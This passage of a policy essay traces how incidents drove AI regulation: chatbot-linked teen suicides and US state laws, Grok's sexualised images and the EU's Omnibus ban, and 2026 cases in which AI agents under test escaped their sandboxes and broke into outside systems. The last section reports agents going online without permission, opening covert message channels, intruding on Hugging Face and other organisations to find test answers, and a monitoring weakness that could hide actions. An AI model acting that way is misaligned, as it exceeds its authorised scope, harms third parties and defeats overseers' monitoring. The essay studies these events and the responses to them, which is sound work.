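Character.AI took longer to act but went further, announcing in October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. SB 243, which Newsom signed the same month, did not require such a ban. Fear of further lawsuits explains the decision better than the statute does, though bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws also pushed the company toward it.

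In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to supply information about companion chatbots and children. Such orders require companies to answer questions but do not accuse them of breaking the law. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

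States acted before Congress. New York passed its law before California did. The law took effect in November 2025, with a self-harm protocol and reminders every three hours, much like those in Padilla's original bill. That timing suggests that California would probably have passed some such law even without Adam Raine's case. The argument that Sewell's death influenced California remains just as strong, because his mother's lawsuit was already public when both legislatures acted. By Mondaq's count, state legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI during 2026.

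State prosecutors have used existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states sued under their consumer-protection statutes, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe while it endangered children and other vulnerable people. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for different ages and would keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that the states' complaints refer to the families' wrongful-death suits, so within about a year states were using private lawsuits in their own cases.

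### Why two deaths moved legislators

People tend to do more for one person whose name and face they know than for a larger number they know only as a statistic, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*. Most experiments on it measure small donations to charity, which are a different kind of decision from a vote in a legislature. Still, Padilla's letter uses this appeal, with several paragraphs about Adam before it mentions that more than nine million Californians use ChatGPT every week.

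Parents can keep officials' attention on such a case long after the first news reports. Garcia came to California twice in 2025 to campaign for SB 243, and in September she and Adam's father testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Maria Raine spoke when Newsom signed Adam's Law. People like them fit poorly into Downs's account of fading attention, because they have a lasting reason to return to the subject and politicians find it hard to refuse to hear them.

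A comparison with adult deaths suggests that the victims' age mattered too. In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The Assembly committee mentioned him two years later, in the same pages as Sewell. His case is only loosely comparable, because he lived abroad and no American family was suing on his behalf. But the American lawsuits also involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims from the motion to coordinate the suits. Three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, and no California law is named after them.

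Child protection also has support from both parties. All seven sponsors of SB 243 were Democrats, yet it passed the Senate by 28 votes to 5 and the Assembly by 59 to 1. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 were Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This support has limits, since only eight attorneys general joined that suit, compared with 42 in the 2023 action against Meta.

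Adam's case also came when a bill was ready, as Kingdon's idea of a policy window requires. SB 243 had already passed the Senate and several committees. The final Senate vote was 33 to 3, slightly more favorable than in June. The news about Adam may have won over a few senators, but so may the amendments, which had made the bill easier to accept.

Lawsuits supplied much of the evidence. A complaint can make private chat records public on the day a family files it, years before any trial. If the case continues, both sides must also exchange internal documents in discovery, which ends if they settle. The families suing OpenAI can share that work because their cases are coordinated. TechNet's coalition argued against the right to sue in SB 243 partly because such rights "heavily incentivize non-public settlements", which give other companies no guidance. The coalition was an interested party,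 but the Character.AI settlements, whose terms are undisclosed, are a good example of the problem it described.

Lawsuits and legislation can reinforce each other. Garcia's suit contributed to SB 243, which gave other families new grounds to sue. Fiscal staff in the California Senate warned that the bill might encourage suits that nobody would otherwise have filed. More suits then give legislators more cases to cite, so the legal pressure on companies increases whether or not their chatbots become safer.

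### What the laws leave out

Both statutes apply to companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs, but not to many business, research and video-game chatbots. They regulate how a system interacts with its users rather than how powerful it may become, so they resemble the car-safety rules of the 1960s more than a limit on development. Adam's Law might delay a launch slightly, because a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Both laws protect adults less than children. The self-harm protocol in SB 243 applies to adults, but the time limits and parental controls in Adam's Law do not, unless a company extends the children's protections to everyone.

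Individual deaths also give weak evidence about how much harm chatbots cause overall. Chatbots have millions of users, so some people who were already at risk will talk to one before they die by suicide, even if it makes no difference. Others may decide against suicide after a conversation, and those cases don't lead to lawsuits. A court can judge whether ChatGPT contributed to one death, but to learn whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use them.

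It is too early to know whether the new measures help. The first annual reports under SB 243 are due on 1 July 2027, and even those may be hard to interpret. An earlier draft of the bill required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users, but such a count rises both when more users are in distress and when detection improves. Comparing states with and without laws will also be difficult, because companies often change a product for the whole country at once.

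Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, well after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them. No court has tested their account. If it is accurate, the controls failed to reach at least one child at risk, but the case cannot show how many others they helped.

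### Age checks and the loss of help

Opponents of these laws fear they will take away something useful. The Assembly committee cited MIT research in which about 12 percent of users had turned to companion chatbots out of loneliness and 14 percent to discuss personal or mental-health problems. A teenager with nobody else to confide in may be worse off without the chatbot. Adam's Law also requires companies to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Notifying parents could save a life, but it could also lead some children to hide their feelings.

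SB 243 is fairly hard to criticize for cutting off help, because it adds a referral to a crisis service and leaves the chatbot available. Adam's Law restricts children more, but parents can change the default limits. Character.AI's own decision to close open-ended chat to all minors caused the most severe loss of access so far. Lawsuits can have the same effect as a ban if a company concludes that teenage customers are not worth the risk.

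The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to SB 243 on constitutional grounds. It considered both the ban on encouraging engagement and the self-harm protocol to be restrictions on speech. It accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, and objected more to the protocol's vagueness than to its purpose. Legislators removed the ban and kept the protocol.

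The privacy objection is harder to answer. TechNet's coalition warned in 2025 that rules for minors would force companies to identify them, and that age verification is intrusive and expensive. SB 243 avoided the problem by protecting only users whom a company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law closes that gap by requiring companies to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. A company that treats everyone as a child doesn't have to check ages at the start, but it may lift the two-hour limit for a user only once it actually knows that the user is not a child.

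## Grok's sexualised images and the European ban

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so the harm and its source were obvious, whereas the chatbot conversations in the suicide cases stayed private until the families went to court. Governments reacted within days. Within a year, the European Union (EU) had banned AI systems that make such images, in a law that also postponed many of the EU's other rules on AI.

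### How many images

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

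The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit research group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated a total of three million sexualised images, which is higher mainly because it includes men and children. For women alone, Newswav gives the centre's figure as almost two million, so the two estimates nearly agree. Their agreement matters because the centre is not a neutral party, and Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X, though a court dismissed the suit.

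The centre also estimated that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated from 101 such images in its sample, so chance alone could move the figure by about 4,500 in either direction.

Neither count measured consent. The centre classed people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so a picture like Musk's would count. The number of images made without consent must therefore be somewhat lower than the totals, but it was still very large. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

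By 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). X itself put the responsibility on users, warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (TechSpot, 2026). The company also had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history, without mentioning the images.

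### Responses in days and in months

The table counts days from 29 December. "At most" marks a step that had happened by the date in question, possibly earlier.

| Response | Days |
|---|---|
| X limits Grok's image-making on the site to paying users | 10 or 11 |
| European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | 14 at most |
| X bars Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing | 16 |
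| UK government brings forward an offence of creating deepfakes | about 17 |
| Investigations under way in the UK, India, Malaysia and the United States | 24 at most |
| Indonesia and Malaysia announce blocks on Grok | 33 at most |
| EU ban enters into force | 210 |
| EU ban applies | 338 |

X's own restrictions came first and reduced the number of images considerably, but did not stop them all. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images after X introduced its paid-only limit. After the stricter rule of 14 January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private.

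It is hard to tell which pressure led X to impose the later restrictions. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that they came after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting". But investigations and general outrage came in the same two weeks.

The British government could act in mid-January because it did not need a new law. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that the government sped up part of an existing statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act. This fits Kingdon's theory, which predicts that officials will reach for a measure that is already finished. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also had existing powers, and it made "urgent contact" with X and xAI about their duties under the Online Safety Act, according to Zeale's *Global backlash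 mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, likewise began with an existing law. It opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. A 2024 EU directive had also made it an offence to create sexual images of someone with AI without their consent, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Together these laws covered the person who asks for an image and the platform that spreads it, but they did not clearly cover the company that builds the system.

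### How the ban entered the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists forbidden practices, and the Commission is supposed to review the list every year. It missed its first deadline, in August 2025. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to add apps that digitally undress people. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) describes the request as a response to the backlash against Grok. A week earlier, the centrist group Renew Europe had written to the Commission's president about Grok and demanded action, according to Rolland-Calligaro's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026).

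A bill to amend the AI Act was already before Parliament. The Commission had proposed this bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, 40 days before X introduced the editing feature. It was meant to make the Act easier and cheaper to follow, and it did not include a ban on intimate images. According to Digital Watch, the members in charge of the bill did not add a ban at first, although other groups were considering one.

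On 6 March Parliament's culture committee proposed a ban, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, included one in its negotiating position. The MEPs in charge of the file then did the same, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. One of them, Michael McNamara, said citizens expected a ban (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 and reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

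None of the passages that justify the ban mentions Grok. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026) refers only to "recent developments" and to the Commission's missed review. In the lead committees' report, published on 19 March (European Parliament, 2026), the recital on the ban refers to the "proliferation" of undressing apps. The recitals of the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cite "technological and societal developments" since 2024 as the reason.

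These documents alone would make a weak case that Grok caused the ban, though a law that applies to every company has little reason to name one of them. The January letters are explicit, and the timing is stronger evidence still, since the same bill had no ban in November and both institutions' positions included one by late March. Grok very probably explains why the ban came in 2026 and in this bill. It explains less about the idea of a ban, because undressing apps had existed for years and the Commission might have banned them anyway if its review had been on time.

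EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the ban purports to address real harms, but calls it rushed and argues that legislators should have used the annual review instead. That would have allowed more care over the wording, but it would also have relied on the Commission to carry out a review that was already months late.

### What the ban covers

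A company may not sell or launch an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the system has another purpose, as Grok does, the company breaks the law when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Safeguards include filters, refusal training and ways to report misuse. Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

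According to the recitals, the ban should also not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. It is therefore meant to make development safer without slowing it, much like the seat-belt rules for cars.

The ban's definition of an intimate image covers exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, and sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people that show none of these, so a picture of an adult in a bikini will usually fall outside the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions that Grok's images included one of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban might not have stopped that image, and it would not have covered many of the others that the two estimates counted, though data-protection or criminal law may still apply to some of them.

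On 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News, though one day is too early to judge the law. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems plausible, because they have turnover to lose and offices in Europe, while small sites abroad often have neither.

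### The duties that the same law postponed

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone tools for sensitive uses, such as choosing among job applicants, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and document how the system works. The Omnibus delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components.

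The delay also has a lasting effect, because a later start exempts more systems. A type of system already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly.

While some rules on artificial images became stricter, another was delayed for some generators. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it, and the Omnibus gave generators already on the market four extra months to comply, rather than the six the Commission had asked for.

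The Commission's main argument was that companies and governments were not ready. The technical standards and official guidance that companies needed to comply were late, and several countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Commission argued that starting on time would raise costs without making the duties effective. It also wanted to help businesses and avoid holding back innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

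In the original proposal, the length of the delay depended on these preparations. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed starting dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer begin earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

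Critics saw the lack of preparation as a pretext. The Greens/EFA group in Parliament called the Omnibus "de-regulation under the pretext of cutting red tape", but also took credit for an amendment that added the ban. EDRi argues that the package weakens the AI Act and encourages companies to lobby for further changes to EU digital law. The culture committee proposed deleting the delay, but its proposal failed.

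The Commission was right about the authorities. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs when the ban began, fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. But national authorities also have to enforce the ban, and legislators did not wait for them before introducing it. Treating the ban differently from the rules on hiring tools is partly justified, because a company needs no technical standard to tell whether its product undresses people, whereas "good enough data" for a hiring tool is much harder to define. Political pressure is the other likely explanation, since millions of people had seen what Grok did and there was no comparable scandal over hiring software that spring.

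In June, Parliament voted on the agreed text, which left members who wanted only the ban or only the delay with an awkward choice. European Parliament's *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, up from 23 abstentions in March. Some of the new abstainers may have wanted the ban but not the delay, though the totals do not show their reasons.

### Why one variable for regulation is too few

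Many models of AI policy have a single quantity called regulation, which rises after an incident. The Omnibus does not fit such a model. Let *b* be the strictness of the rules on intimate images and *h* the strictness of the rules on high-risk systems. A single index would combine them:

R = w₁b + w₂h

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the modeller's judgement of how much each rule matters. The Omnibus raised *b* and, until the postponed dates, left *h* lower than it would have been. If w₁ is large, R rises and the Grok scandal appears to have made European AI regulation stricter in general, including for hiring software. If w₂ is large, R falls and public harm appears to lead governments to deregulate. Both conclusions are false, because the Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal began. The incident changed *b* but did not prevent the delay.

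The index also depends on whether the model counts rules that are scheduled but not yet in force. In July 2026, the Omnibus postponed high-risk duties that would have started protecting people in August. A model that counts scheduled rules would show this loosening at once, while one that counts only rules in force would show no change that July.

The same problem affects the thermostat equation, in which public demand for more regulation depends on how much already exists. Newspapers gave the ban far more striking headlines than the delay. Voters who heard only about the ban might conclude that Europe had become stricter and ask for less regulation, even if they would have objected to the delay had they known about it.

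## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: what companies and governments did

During developers' tests in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments built to contain them and entered other organisations' computers. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These incidents happened out of public view, unlike Grok's behaviour, which anyone with an X account could see. Developers need no permit to train or test a model, so no American agency could respond as California's DMV did with Cruise. The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

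### From the event to the admission

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were supposed to work offline and separately. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers to 11 July and attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

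Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July. It had concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). On 19 July OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own network. They linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. Without that disclosure, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents were responsible.

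Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team used a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later gave the team access to its models without those filters.

OpenAI admitted the break-in ten days after it happened, which is quick, but the company had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message channel and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to the same channel and decided the evaluation could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

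The admission led Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models, to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

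Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that happened during tests. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
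| OpenAI agents exchange messages and go online during training | from May | late May | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | from 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | April to July | late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | September | by 20 September | by 25 September |

The dates for Anthropic's break-ins come from *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its summary is AI-generated, so the dates may be wrong. If they are right, the earliest break-in went unreported for at least three months, and for almost all of that time nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

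This sequence also makes the summer's incident count hard to interpret, because the reported share of break-ins jumped once companies started looking for them after 21 July.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic became the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training (Nolan, 2026).

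| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | summer, announced 18 August | after two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | summer | 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | late September | replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
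| Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments | after the July findings | most resumed within weeks, some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | after the July findings | no end date given on 31 August |

The Hugging Face attack was one of two reasons for OpenAI's August pause. The other, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), was early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. Even without the attack, OpenAI would probably have tightened security for such a model, though perhaps later and with less urgency.

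Anthropic's best-known reorganisation began before the company had discovered the break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) includes the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in its account of the company's response. Gizmodo, however, dates the transfers to early April, when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The pauses in training are better evidence of a reaction, since Anthropic said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests.

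Some of the changes at OpenAI were expensive. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that the monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also reported significant costs and delays to its research.

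These measures did not prevent another escape. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In June, staff had let a suspicious evaluation continue, but this time the company halted training of all its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training 11 days after the pause began (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by much of the web's software, so fixing it also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

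Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but two outside organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, METR and Redwood Research, also examined its internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. In October they said they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Development at OpenAI therefore probably became safer after July, but the evidence for how much safer comes largely from the company itself.

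Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that imitates the faulty set-up and has no permitted solution. To pass, a model must give up on the task and stay within its limits. The test should catch a repeat of what happened in July, but a model may still fail in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

The pauses slowed development by weeks. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Nearly two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and advertised it as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. With so much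 money at stake, neither company had much reason to stay paused while the other trained.

Both companies have acknowledged the problem. In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published five days later, asked for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. A verifiable arrangement would let each company slow down without trusting its rivals' word. No such arrangement existed in early December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described developers as pressing ahead with more advanced models.

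### Inquiries and a voluntary accord

Officials who could not order a pause sought documents and answers from OpenAI instead. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who co-wrote the GUARD Act on AI companions, told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee would investigate. He asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Both inquiries name the attack as their subject, so the causal link between the incident and the government response is unusually clear.

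The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers has a weaker link to the break-ins. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, but it reportedly began before OpenAI's admission in July. The Australian Parliament also held an inquiry. It had a domestic reason to do so, since the Medicare files belonged to an Australian public service.

President Donald Trump preferred agreements with the companies. In August the White House gave a few of them an outline of a voluntary security framework, which included a process for reviewing advanced models before wide release. The White House did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text.

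On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation. The accord covers more companies than the pauses did, and outside auditors might find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not report. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that finds an audit too slow or too embarrassing can ignore it without breaking the law. The accord looks more like an alternative to legislation than a first step towards it. Two weeks earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, and in the same remarks he argued that the industry could police itself.

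### State laws and federal bills

Illinois enacted SB 315, a safety law for frontier developers, on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face and 15 days before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. If the governor had signed it three weeks later, it would have looked like a quick response to the attack. Most of the other measures also originated before the attack.

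| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | enacted | signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | enacted, in force from January 2027 | signed December 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | enacted | signed 6 July 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | enacted | introduced 2025, signed September 2026 |
| Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal's AI testing bill | introduced | 2025 |
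| Congress, AI Incident Reporting Act | introduced | 25 June 2026 |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | introduced | draft 4 June, bill 23 July 2026 |
| Congress, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | introduced | September 2026 |

California's two new laws are the hardest to classify. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills more than a year before the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have inspired them. The break-ins may still have helped the bills pass their final votes or made the governor more willing to sign them. That would be an effect on timing, like that of the *Exxon Valdez* on the oil-spill bill.

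Work on the FRONTIER Act began before OpenAI's admission, although the bill appeared in Congress two days after it. Its main authors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the draft it came from on 4 June (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report safety incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). With that power, the government could have ordered the kind of pause that OpenAI chose for itself, if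 officials had known about the danger and judged it grave enough.

Many other federal proposals had not become bills. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable for certain harms their systems cause, was a discussion draft. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had published a framework of six principles that includes mandatory incident reports. Lists of "AI legislation" from the autumn mix such documents with formal bills and so exaggerate how far Congress had got.

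### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

The elections for Congress took place on 3 November, 105 days after OpenAI's admission. In Kingdon's terms, the break-ins had supplied a problem and several drafts were ready, but the president and the Speaker of the House lacked the political will to act. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Johnson argued that the United States would lose its lead over China if it slowed development (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). As Speaker, he largely controlled which bills reached a vote, and he signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

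Trump was already hostile to AI rules before the incidents. In December 2025 he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and members of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, then divided people who agreed that AI needed safety rules. For three years, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. That provision made the bill more attractive to companies that wanted one national standard, but it lost the support of some Democrats and safety advocates, who feared that a weaker federal law would replace existing state laws.

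Most bills in the Senate need 60 of its 100 votes, so neither party could act alone. The Republican leader, John Thune, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released a text by mid-September, and his deputy John Barrasso saw no solution that would get a vote. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought a faster route for a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

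Committee rules slowed the legislation further. Obernolte and Trahan's original draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. Some of these cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contained the main safety rules, was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

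Lack of time is at most part of the explanation. Congress often takes years over a complicated law, so 105 days may have been too short. California and Illinois enacted AI safety laws in those months or just before them, but their legislatures had started earlier. However, Johnson and Trump opposed binding rules on principle, and neither suggested that he would support them if given another month to prepare.

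### The break-ins, a resignation and an essay

Two other events make it harder to measure how the break-ins affected Congress. In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and asked for coordination within the industry and between governments.

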